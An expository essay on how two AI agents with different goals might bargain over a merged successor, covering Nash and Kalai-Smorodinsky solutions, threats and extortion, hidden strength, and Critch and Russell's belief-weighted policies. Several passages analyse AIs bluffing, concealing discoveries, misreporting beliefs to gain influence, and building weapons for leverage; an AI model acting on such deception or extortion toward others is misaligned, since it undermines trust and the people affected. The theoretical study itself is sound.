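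Ngo responded to the frontier argument by saying that agents can't build every merger they can describe. To carry out one fully consistent plan, one party might have to give the other all the power and trust it to keep counting the first party's utility, which would be foolish. Each may prefer to keep some power and accept the waste, as countries accept the inefficiency of democracy. This is a serious objection to a merger in which one of the original agents takes charge, but a much weaker one to a new machine that belongs to neither side, provided both can be sure what it will do.

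## How is each side's share of the successor's goals settled?

Because every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum, A and B don't have to haggle over weights. They can agree on an outcome and read the weights off the slope of the frontier there. The two-region frontier hides this, since a third of all possible weights lead to its corner, so take a curved one instead. Suppose A's utility *u*₁ and B's utility *u*₂ can reach any point on or below the curve

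*u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁²,

with (1, 0) the best outcome for A and (0, 1) the best for B. At any point on the curve, a tiny further gain for A costs B 2*u*₁ times as much. A successor with weight *w* on A stays at that point only if this exchange leaves its total unchanged, which gives

*w* = 2*u*₁ / (1 + 2*u*₁).

The parties bargain over which point on the curve to choose, and that choice determines A's weight in the successor's goals. If they settle on utilities of 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, A's weight is 0.5. If they settle on 0.8 for A and 0.36 for B, it is about 0.62.

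### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. He then laid down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

1. No available outcome would give both parties more.
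2. The units and zero points of the two utility scales make no difference.
3. If the two positions are interchangeable, both parties get the same.
4. If the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other outcomes become unavailable.

Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the outcome that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what A and B get at the disagreement point, or their fallbacks for short.

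On the curve, if both fallbacks are 0, the product of the two utilities is highest where A gets 0.577 and B gets 0.667. The proof that the parties choose this point starts by changing the units so that it becomes (1, 1). In the new units, no outcome's utilities add up to more than 2, because if they did, the parties could mix that outcome with (1, 1) in a lottery and reach a higher product. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where the two utilities add up to 2. In that larger set, the first and third conditions leave only (1, 1). By the fourth condition, the parties still choose (1, 1) when the extra outcomes are removed, and by the second, they choose the same point in the old units.

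The weights also follow from the proof. In the new units, each party gains 1 and the successor gives them equal weight, so in the old units each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. B's gain is 1.155 times A's, so A's weight is 1.155 times B's, and A has about 0.54 of the total weight.

Now suppose A could get 0.3 on its own. The Nash outcome moves to about 0.686 for A and 0.529 for B, and A's weight rises to about 0.58. The agents' preferences and the plans open to the successor haven't changed, but the successor will care more about paperclips for as long as it exists, because A had less to lose if the talks failed.

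Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a successor that weighted their utilities equally would have let Bill keep it. To reproduce the bargain, the successor would need to weight Jack's utility between two and three times as heavily as Bill's. Each person's units are arbitrary, and the bargain determines the scale for comparing them.

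Another interpretation of the Nash solution compares the risks of breakdown that each side would accept to get its way. *Nash Bargaining Solution* (2025), a lecture note, explains this version, which goes back to Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson in 1992. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 and A demands 0.7 instead of 0.577, which would leave B with 0.51. A would accept up to a 17.5% risk that the talks collapse to get the higher share. B would accept up to a 23.5% risk to hold A to the original terms, so B can answer A's threat with an equally risky one. The Nash outcome is the only one at which each party can answer every such demand.

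### A rival condition

Critics have disputed the fourth condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of conditions also leads to a unique solution. As Rachmilevitch describes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, both solutions satisfy symmetry, indifference to units and a slightly weaker form of efficiency. Among the rules that satisfy these three, Nash's is the only one whose result doesn't change when unchosen outcomes are removed, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only monotonic one, meaning that B doesn't end up with less if new possibilities raise the most B could get at every level of utility for A while A's own best outcome stays the same.

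Nash's rule can break this condition. Suppose both parties' fallback payoffs are 0 and they can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and any lottery among them. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). Then someone discovers a technique that makes (1, 0.7) possible. For any given payoff to A, B could now get at least as much as before, yet Nash's rule selects (1, 0.7), and B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. If B made the discovery, B would benefit from keeping it secret until after the merger.

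Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could get. The solution lies where the frontier meets a line from the disagreement point to the usually unattainable point at which both parties have their best outcomes. After the discovery, both get 0.77, so B has no reason to hide the discovery. On the curve, the rule gives each party 0.618 and gives A a weight of 0.55.

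The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a weakness too, because agents that expect to bargain by it can gain by eliminating each other's best options. Suppose A makes every plan that gives B more than 0.8 impossible. Nobody was going to choose those plans, so losing them changes nothing under Nash's rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's share falls from 0.618 to 0.54 because the most B could possibly get is now lower. Neither condition seems so compelling that two AIs with different interests would be sure to agree on it, and if they disagree about which rule to use, they have to bargain over that as well.

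### Odds of victory

A simpler proposal, which appears in both the 2017 discussion of mergers and Scott Alexander's story, is to predict who would win a war and divide the larger total accordingly. But weighting each side's goals by its odds of winning doesn't necessarily give it that share of the total. If A would win two wars out of three and the weights on the curve matched those odds, the successor would choose (1, 0). B would get 0, so it would rather fight.

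The odds of winning a war make more sense as part of the disagreement point. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, A's fallback is two thirds of 0.8, or 0.53, and B's is 0.27. Nash's rule then gives A about 0.70 and B about 0.51, with a weight of 0.58 on A. Strength still affects the split, but B always gets more than it would from fighting.

A party can also improve its terms by worsening the other's fallback. In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, the defender of mergers remarked that if a paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority. Suppose A's fallback is 0 and B's is 0.4, which gives A 0.447 and B 0.8 under Nash's rule. If A acquires a button that would halve B's fallback, A gets 0.516 and B gets 0.733. A's weight rises from 0.47 to 0.51, although A never presses the button and would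 gain nothing by pressing it.

A critic in that discussion concluded that the paperclip AI would have a motive to build such weapons, and that this would start an arms race. The defender replied that it needn't build them, because the parties would work out what each would lose in an arms race or a war and account for those losses in the initial bargain. If both can make that forecast, they avoid spending resources on weapons. But B still concedes a larger share to A because of weapons A could have built, and agents that foresee such mergers have a reason to become dangerous early.

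### Bargaining and extortion

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations involving threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and these choices determine the disagreement point from which they bargain. Nash assumed that the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats, since a threat would have no force if the party making it could back down at the last moment. The version Nash wrote for RAND in 1950 derives the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player acts for itself.

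In Nash's game, threats affect the division. If the parties can divide 100 units in any way and each has a fallback of 30, they get 50 each. If A commits itself to a scorched-earth policy that would leave A with 20 and B with 0 should they fail to agree, the division becomes 60–40. In general, A gets half of the total plus half of the difference between the fallbacks, so A gains as much by lowering B's fallback by one unit as by raising its own by one. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, one of a series of posts about this problem, describes each side in the fight behind such solutions as maximising its own utility minus the other's. B can threaten too, which limits what A can extract, but if A is better at destruction, the successor will give more weight to A's goals.

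With more than two parties, groups can also threaten to leave. Ray and Vohra (2024) give axioms under which a group's threat constrains the bargain but does not raise its members' starting points. Suppose three AIs can together make 1 unit, A and B could make 0.6 without C, and no other pair or single AI could make anything. If A and B started from 0.3 each and all three split the remaining 0.4 equally, A and B would get 0.43 each and C would get 0.13. Under Ray and Vohra's solution, each gets a third, because A and B then have 0.67 between them, which is more than the 0.6 they could make by leaving.

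A LessWrong contributor made a more direct attempt to take the profit out of threats in 2022. The proposal, called the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), is easiest to see when only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Say that Bob has three options:

| Bob's action | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| his favourite | 41 | 10 |
| the best for both together | 30 | 60 |
| spite | 20 | −60 |

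If Bob can use spite as his threat, Nash's 1953 approach gives him 85 of their joint total of 90 and leaves Alice with 5. Under the ROSE value, Alice transfers 11 to Bob, just enough to make the joint plan as good for him as his favourite action, so he gets 41 and she keeps 49. Bob's spiteful action doesn't affect this split, because he wouldn't take it for its own sake. When both parties can act, each party's value is the average of two equally weighted cases, one where it moves first and one where it moves second. The first mover secures what it can by acting and transferring to the other the least that will win its cooperation. The second mover keeps whatever gain remains.

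In a pure bargaining problem such as the curve, each party's highest demand is the best outcome that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The ROSE point lies halfway between these two demands along the frontier's tangent. Here are the three rules' results, with A's utility first:

| Fallbacks of A and B | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.56 |
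| 0.3 and 0 | 0.69, 0.53 | 0.70, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.50 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.82, 0.33 | 0.73, 0.46 | 0.67, 0.56 |

The last row describes a weapon that would make failed talks far worse for B than total surrender. The weapon halves B's share under Nash's rule but doesn't reduce it under ROSE. ROSE protects B only partially, however. If B's fallback is 0.4 and A can halve it, B's share under ROSE falls from 0.73 to 0.64, a bigger drop than under Nash's rule, because B was relying on that fallback to limit what A could reasonably demand.

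ROSE also leaves room for some threats to work, as the proposal's author acknowledged. It disregards a weapon that would do the same damage whatever the victim does, but a threat to do damage only if the victim responds in a way the threatener dislikes can still be profitable. The profit is proportional to what the threatener gains, so a threat that would bring A $10 and cost B $100 earns A about $10. Some problems also have several ROSE points, which leaves the parties to bargain over which one to use.

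A deeper difficulty is defining a threat. One test is whether an agent would take the same action against a rock, which can't respond to pressure. A would fight for territory that a rock occupied, so A's expected gain from war passes the test, while a button that only destroys staples fails it. But a commenter on the ROSE proposal pointed out that an honest baker fails it too. Once Bob has baked a loaf, his only alternative to giving it to Alice is to throw it away, so she owes him a cent. If they had agreed on the price before he spent a dollar on ingredients, she would have owed him $1.01. His refusal to accept less than $1.01 therefore seems like fair trade or extortion depending on when the bargaining starts. The test also gives no answer when two drivers speed towards each other and each regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat to ignore. Nobody has found a definition that handles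 all such cases, and one participant in the debate over mergers called this the hardest part of the bargaining problem.

### Hidden strength

Nash's theory assumes that both sides know the fallbacks. With A's secret weapon, war is worth 108 paperclips to A and 12 staples to B. The part of the frontier that both sides prefer to this war is straight. Rachmilevitch notes that when the frontier is straight, any rule that meets the three common conditions gives each party at least as much as it would get at the midpoint. The midpoint is efficient, so Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select it, giving A 126 paperclips and B 48 staples. Without the weapon, each side would get 100. A believable claim to have it would therefore gain A 26 paperclips and lose B 52 staples.

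The defender of mergers proposed that B promise A a larger share if A can prove its claim. But once B has inspected the weapon, it may be able to build a defence. War would then be an even contest again, and a fresh bargain would give A only 100. B must therefore commit itself to the terms that would have applied before the inspection, and A must be sure that B can't escape them. Another participant noted that each side has to assume the other will exploit any gap in the commitments, and has to assume the worst about what the other knows if disclosure is imperfect, so either problem takes away some of the deal's value.

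The defender also proposed settling the matter by a simulated war or a real war in 1% of the universe. A simulation is only as accurate as the information about weapons and plans that the parties put into it, so it requires the same disclosures. A small real war doesn't require them in advance. But if the winner takes everything, two evenly matched agents can expect just under 75 each, while a compromise successor would give each of them 100. They would do better to use the small war to estimate the odds and then bargain. That brings back the incentive to bluff, since either side could commit reserves to the small war that it couldn't have spared across the whole territory.

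### Bargaining before a random draw

If real strength causes so much trouble, the parties could bargain from an artificial disagreement point instead. Dai suggested this in 2010 for an AI meant to represent a group of *N* people. Each person gets an AI with their utility function, and a random draw at a preannounced time will choose one of these AIs to take over the universe. Until then the AIs negotiate, with help enforcing any agreement. Each has a 1/*N* chance of ruling if they fail to agree, so all have the same bargaining power. If they all agree, it no longer matters which AI is drawn.

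For two parties on the curve, the draw is worth 0.5 to each. Nash's rule then gives A about 0.61 and B about 0.63, with a weight of 0.55 on A. When A and B bargain over the two regions, the draw is worth 75 to each, and they would agree on 100. If they divide a cake and value every slice equally, they can't improve on the draw, and one of them gets the cake.

One objection was that powerful members of the group would never give up their advantages for an equal chance. Dai answered that the main idea was to combine preferences through supervised bargaining, and that the scheme could use unequal chances if equal ones proved impractical or wrong. That change would answer the objection, but whoever set the chances would then have to decide the shares. Another objection was that people could give their AIs exaggerated preferences to win concessions, which is one form of a more general problem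 in which agents alter their goals before they bargain.

Threats can also return, because an AI might promise to rule horribly if it wins the draw and the others haven't made concessions to it. Dai proposed that each AI count anything worse than the draw as exactly as bad as the draw. This floor would have to apply to whole plans, not to single outcomes. If A counted B's victory as 0.5 instead of 0, a coin toss for absolute rule would seem worth 0.75 to A, and B would make the same mistake. Both would then reject the compromise, which gives each of them less than 0.75.

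### The case for impartial weights

Power matters less for agents that never meet. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld considers agents in distant parts of a vast universe who can't communicate, trade or fight. Because they reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to promote the others' goals is evidence that the others will do the same. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that favour none of them.

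The argument against favouring oneself also applies outside this unusual setting. Suppose two agents in the same position can each either take 1 unit of utility or give the other 1.4. If each puts a weight of 0.6 on its own utility and 0.4 on the other's, it values giving at 0.56 and keeping at 0.6. Both therefore keep, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 1.4. The agents can gain from further trades until they share one set of weights. Oesterheld was moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes utility in this way, but had no formal proof.

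Impartial weights are harder to identify. A common suggestion is to rescale each utility function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then add them up. Oesterheld objects that some parties would be better off refusing. For example, a millionaire who merged with a beggar on these terms would devote half the fortune to the beggar's wishes and get little back. The method can favor one side even between equals. An agent that cares mostly about one rarely attainable state would nearly always lose to an agent that sorts all outcomes into good and bad, because most decisions would barely change the first agent's score.

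As a starting point, Oesterheld prefers weights that give every party the same expected gain from the compromise. This still requires a common scale, but a mistake in the scale only makes the gains uneven and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. Bargaining power still affects the result. On the curve, equal gains mean 0.618 for each party when both fallbacks are 0. If A's fallback rises to 0.3, A gets 0.745 and B gets 0.445, which favours A more than Nash's rule does. Oesterheld also thinks that gains should probably be proportional to the resources that agents with each set of values contribute, since otherwise agents whose values are common would have little reason to join.

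The result also depends on when the parties choose the weights. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite taste. Each will be able to send itself some cake or send the other 20% more. Suppose the flavours are equally likely, the smaller amount is one slice, and a slice is worth two units of utility to the agent that prefers its flavour and one unit to the other. If the agents agree on equal weights before they know the flavour, all the cake will go to whoever likes it better, and each can expect 2.2 units. If they wait until they know the flavour and then choose weights that benefit them both, each will send its cake to the other. Each would then average 1.8 units over the two flavours, compared with 1.5 without any compromise.

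The same reasoning applies to strength. Two AIs that don't yet know which of them will be more powerful could both accept equal weights, and neither would then get better terms by building weapons. Once they know, the stronger one will want the bargain to start from what it could win by force.

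## What if the two sides disagree about the facts?

So far A and B have agreed about every probability that matters. Dai's original proposal allowed for agents that disagree, by having the successor combine their priors as well as their utility functions. In the message about the all-or-nothing AIs, Dai also described a case where this fails.

Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try combinations the next day for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their priors differ, and so do their guesses. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than keeping the dollar. If they merged into a successor with the average of their priors, it would give each guess a 45% chance of being right. An attempt would then be worth 0.45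 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than the 2 from keeping the dollar, so the successor would try neither guess. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

The example also depends on the AIs wanting different things. If neither cared which of them got the contents, two attempts would be worth about 2.7 to each AI, since each doubts the other's guess, while two unspent dollars would be worth 4. Both would then welcome a successor that left the safe alone. The problem arises when each AI wants the contents for itself, because averaging makes the successor use B's doubts to decide whether A's prize is worth pursuing.

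### A bet about a cake

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a successor should do instead, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated the result. Two parties build a machine that will act for them over a fixed number of steps. Each party has its own utility function over the whole course of events and its own model of the machine's situation, which gives probabilities for how the world will respond to the machine's actions and for what the machine will observe. The two models must agree only on the number of steps and on which actions and observations are possible. The machine remembers everything and follows a policy, a rule that picks an action (or a lottery over actions) for every possible history. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party and at least as good for the other, when each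 party judges by its own beliefs before the machine starts.

In their example, a robot will either split a cake between Alice and Bob or give all of it to one of them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, so both prefer this bet to an even split, which gives them 20 each.

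A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice has less than a third of the weight, the robot gives Bob the whole cake. If she has more than two thirds, it gives her the whole cake, and in between it splits the cake. The colour doesn't affect the choice because it doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys cake. It could matter only at exactly one third or two thirds, where two options tie and the robot might use the colour to choose between them. But at one third the options are splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20. At two thirds they are splitting it and giving it all to Alice, so Bob can't expect more than 20.

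### Why the weights have to move

The argument from the Pareto frontier still works if it compares whole plans. Put what Alice expects from each plan, by her own beliefs, on one axis and what Bob expects, by his, on the other. As before, every plan on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. With equal weights, the bet has the highest score:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
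| Red cake to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Always split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Red cake to Bob, green to Alice | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The weights on plans stay fixed, but seeing the cake changes the weights the robot uses to decide what to do next.

To find the plans on the frontier, Critch and Russell imagine a hidden coin that decides whose model is true. With probability *w*₁ the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the one to maximise, and with probability *w*₂ the same holds for Bob. A policy's expected utility is then *w*₁ times the utility Alice expects from it plus *w*₂ times the utility Bob expects from it. This is the same weighted sum as before, so the plans on the frontier are the best policies for the hidden-coin world.

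The robot never sees the coin, but everything it observes is evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on Alice's side is proportional to *w*₁ multiplied by the probability that Alice's model gave to the observations. At each step, the robot therefore picks the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂,

where *P*₁ is the probability Alice's prior gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given its own actions, and *E*₁ is the utility Alice would now expect from the action. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same quantities for Bob. The robot uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened.

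Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a 90% chance and Bob 10%, so their weights are now 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. The robot gives it to Alice, as the bet requires.

If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights are always multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are this special case. A mild disagreement may also make no difference to a single choice. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, a red cake would shift the weights to 60–40, and the robot would still split it. But the shifts accumulate over repeated observations. Suppose the robot watches coin tosses, and Alice thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time while Bob thinks it is fair.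 Each head multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.2, and each tail by 0.8. After 50 heads and 50 tails, Bob has nearly eight times Alice's weight.

Critch interprets the machine as a device for settling bets. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, she should ask for more influence if they appear and offer him more if they don't. If they start with equal weights, then under the theorem Alice gets 4.5 times Bob's weight if the Horsemen appear, and Bob gets 8 times hers if they don't. A policy isn't Pareto optimal if it could settle another bet that both parties want to make.

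*Complete Class*, a post on the foundations of decision theory, compares this to futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that citizens vote on values while a betting market judges which policies would achieve them. A citizen who bets badly under futarchy loses money but keeps an equal vote, whereas under Critch's theorem people bet their votes. The post calls this rather harsh, and suggests that real people would not bet away their whole share and would want to look after anyone who did. How much the loser keeps depends on the utility functions. If each person's utility were the square root of their share of the cake, a red cake would leave Bob with about 1% of it. With logarithmic utilities, he would keep 10%.

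### Back to the safe

The same rule removes the obstacle in Dai's example. With equal starting weights, trying A's guess and giving A the contents scores 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35, while leaving A its dollar scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the successor tries the guess. It tries B's guess for the same reason. The AIs don't have to agree in advance on who gets the contents. A gave its own guess a 90% chance and B gave it at most 10%, so if that guess opens the safe, A's weight rises to at least nine times B's and the successor gives the contents to A.

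The merger can even do better than separate attempts. Suppose the successor tries A's guess first. If it works, B's dollar is unspent and goes to A too, because A now has most of the weight. A expects 0.9 × (3 + 2) = 4.5. B still expects 2.7, because if B's guess is right, A's attempt fails and the successor tries B's next. If they toss a fair coin to decide whose guess goes first, each expects 3.6.

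Overconfidence about war can block a merger in the same way. Suppose A and B, in their two-region territory, are each 90% sure of winning a war. Each then expects 108 from war, and no fixed compromise can give both of them more than 100. But suppose they can build a successor that first runs a harmless trial of strength, which each is 90% sure of winning. The winner's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, enough for the successor to make only the winner's product. Each side would expect 0.9 × 150 = 135, so both would prefer the merger to war. However, the loser might not accept the result of the trial.

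### A demonstration on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the theorem. It moves around a simulated frozen lake, a grid of squares with two goals. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20% chance of sliding the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The agent can always see where it is, so it only has to learn which party is right about the ice.

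In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner, but after eight successful moves it turned downwards and went to goal 1. It turned because, under the theorem, each success increased the first party's relative weight. The first party had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied that weight by 1.25, and eight of them multiplied it by about 6. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent's first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

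At each point in a run, the researchers also estimated the reward the losing party would expect, by averaging over 100 simulations in which that party's beliefs were true. In the first run, the second party's forecast stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, the first party knew after one move that it would get nothing.

These runs illustrate the theorem, since the researchers designed the agent to behave this way. But they show how abruptly a party can go from expecting success to having no stake in the project. Because the second party expected some moves to succeed anyway, eight successes in a row didn't greatly surprise it, and it had little warning before the agent changed course.

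### What the parties must know about each other

The theorem assumes that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and neither wants to change its mind as a result. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same prior can't have common knowledge that they disagree, so under Critch and Russell's assumption, a lasting disagreement must come from different priors.

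If the disagreement comes from different evidence, the side that knows less can lose out by accepting the bet. Suppose Bob predicts that the cake will be green because he has already seen it. If he bets without telling Alice what he saw, he gets 30 and she gets nothing. If he tells her, they split the cake and get 20 each. Alice should ask why Bob is so confident before she agrees to the bet. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but leaves the terms of such a trade as an open problem.

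The parties may also lie about their beliefs. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for the machine-learning conference NIPS thought that the scheme prevents cheating, because a party gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch was less sure, and the cake example shows why. Suppose the weights start out equal and Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake will be red. A red cake still shifts the weights to 5 to 1 in her favour, so she gets all of it. But a green cake shifts them to only 9 to 5 in Bob's favour, so the robot splits it instead of giving him the whole cake. By her real beliefs, hiding her confidence raises what Alice expects to get from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29.

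Bob can protect himself by bargaining over the outcome instead of accepting equal starting weights by default. Given his beliefs, the policy that Alice's lie produces is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to him, which is less than an even split. The theorem doesn't specify the starting weights, and it allows a policy that serves only Alice, so the parties still need a bargaining rule and a disagreement point.

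Another assumption is that the parties stop acting once they have built the machine. This fits two AIs that hand over everything and shut down better than it fits two countries that share an AI, because both countries will still be there when it starts to favour one of them. Critch and Russell acknowledge that owners usually remain in their machine's environment and that allowing for this is a separate technical challenge. Their model also sharply separates the machine from its surroundings. This separation fails if others can copy or simulate the machine, which Critch feared might expose it to extortion.

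### When both agree for incompatible reasons

Economists have long been suspicious of agreements like the cake bet. Alice wants the bet because she expects a red cake, and Bob wants it because he expects a green one. Whatever the colour, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while a split gives them 40 in total. Each would need more than a two-thirds chance of winning to prefer the bet, so no single belief about the colour could lead both of them to prefer it. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin named this spurious unanimity. The standard illustration, from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, is two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning.

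Mongin proved in 1995 that if a group respects every unanimous preference and maximises expected utility with a single set of beliefs, its preferences must copy those of one member, unless all members have the same beliefs or the same utility function (as summarised by Brandl (2020) in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*). Critch and Russell's machine escapes this because the value it places on an outcome doesn't depend on the outcome alone. In the hidden-coin world, it values Alice's slice of cake only if the coin landed on her side, whereas Mongin's group must value the slice the same however the coin landed.

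Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) keep the ordinary form of group preference but require the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they all agree on the probability of every outcome of the options in question. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its beliefs must be a weighted average of their beliefs. Brandl adds conditions on how the group should respond when members' preferences change, including equal treatment of all members. These lead to a single rule, which averages the members' beliefs and adds up their utility functions after the 0-to-1 rescaling that Oesterheld criticised.

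This is close to the successor that both AIs rejected in Dai's example. It would split the cake and leave the safe alone, and both choices have some merit. An outside observer who gave each guess a 45% chance would expect separate attempts to yield 2.7 units in total while using up dollars worth 4 units. A designer who wants what is best for both AIs and doesn't know which is right might reasonably build the averaging successor. But the AIs decide whether to join by their own beliefs, and by those beliefs they do better apart. Critch and Russell's rule is therefore more plausible for a voluntary merger, even though it lets the parties make bets that an outsider would advise against.

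Their rule assumes that each party can state exact probabilities, which the NIPS reviewers considered unrealistic. One reviewer also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours someone else.

Later research has tried to avoid requiring exact beliefs. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) let each person consider a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. Suppose Alice puts the chance of a red cake between 60% and 90%, and Bob puts it between 30% and 60%. A group can respect all their unanimous preferences and give both of them positive weight only if it uses 60%, the one probability in both ranges. If the ranges didn't overlap, the group would have to ignore one of them to respect those preferences.

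Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, showed that overlapping ranges are not enough when people consider some probabilities more plausible than others. The group then has to ignore someone unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible. If Alice's best estimate is 61% and Bob's is 60%, the impossibility returns, however similar their views are otherwise. Nakamura notes that research on markets has found the same condition. When total wealth is certain, traders with such beliefs can reach an efficient allocation without betting only if they share a most plausible belief. The impossibility therefore arises in the same circumstances in which people would want to bet.

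Sharing the whole range of probabilities doesn't prevent spurious agreement either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. In one state of the world it would give Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it would give Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both put the probability of the first state anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80% the reform is worth 10 to Ann, and at 20% it is worth 10 to Bob, so neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good. But their combined payoff from the reform is −40 in either state, so weighing their interests equally would favor the status quo. If the group had to withhold judgment because Ann and Bob both do, it could not weigh their interests equally.

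Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply their principle only where people want the same outcomes. For each combination of its members' plausible probabilities, the group's range of beliefs must then include at least one weighted average. This prevents the group from adopting Ann's most optimistic estimate and discarding the rest. A successor built this way would still be unable to compare some options, so its makers would need to specify what it should do in those cases.

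### Redescribing beliefs as values

A participant in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* proposed a way to avoid disagreement about probabilities. An agent that is 90% sure a coin will land heads makes the same choices as one that considers the coin fair but cares nine times as much about what happens after heads as after tails. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so moving a factor from one to the other doesn't change any decision. Two AIs with different priors can therefore adopt the same prior, turn their disagreement into a difference in values, and merge with fixed weights.

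This works for the cake. Suppose Alice and Bob both give red a 50% chance, but Alice's utility is multiplied by 1.8 if the cake is red and 0.2 if it is green, and Bob's by the reverse. When the cake is red, a successor that adds up these utilities gives a score of 54 to letting Alice have it, 40 to splitting it, and 6 to letting Bob have it. These are twice the scores of 27, 20 and 3 under Critch and Russell's rule, so their shifting weights and the fixed weights used here describe the same successor.

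The participant noted an exception for worlds that one AI considers impossible. Any amount of caring multiplied by a probability of zero is zero, so that AI expects to lose nothing if the successor serves only the other AI in those worlds. The same thing happened to the party on the frozen lake that had ruled out slipping.

Others in the discussion objected that calling a belief a value doesn't make it one. The method works for making decisions but not for forecasting. They also pointed out that it requires knowing the other agent's utility function, and suspected that it would become unmanageable when consequences interact. Ideal expected utility maximisers can in principle handle interactions by rescaling the utility of each complete course of events, but in practice there may be far too many of these to rescale.

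The difference between beliefs and values matters if a belief may be mistaken. Suppose Alice's 90% comes from an error in her reasoning that nobody has noticed. She would want the successor to correct it, because she wants cake and doesn't care about its colour. But if the successor treats the 90% as a fact about how much she cares, it has no reason to look for the error. The redescription is therefore safest when the parties have already exchanged their evidence and arguments, and Critch and Russell assume that they have.

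### Agents that choose a plan once

When someone raised Critch's result in the 2019 discussion of how well AIs might coordinate, Dai suggested that it might not apply to agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent uses its original prior to choose a complete plan covering everything it might observe, instead of revising its probabilities before it chooses. Its observations only determine which part of the plan it carries out. Dai expected AIs that can merge to use decision procedures that stay the same under merging, and thought that updateless decision theory might already be one.

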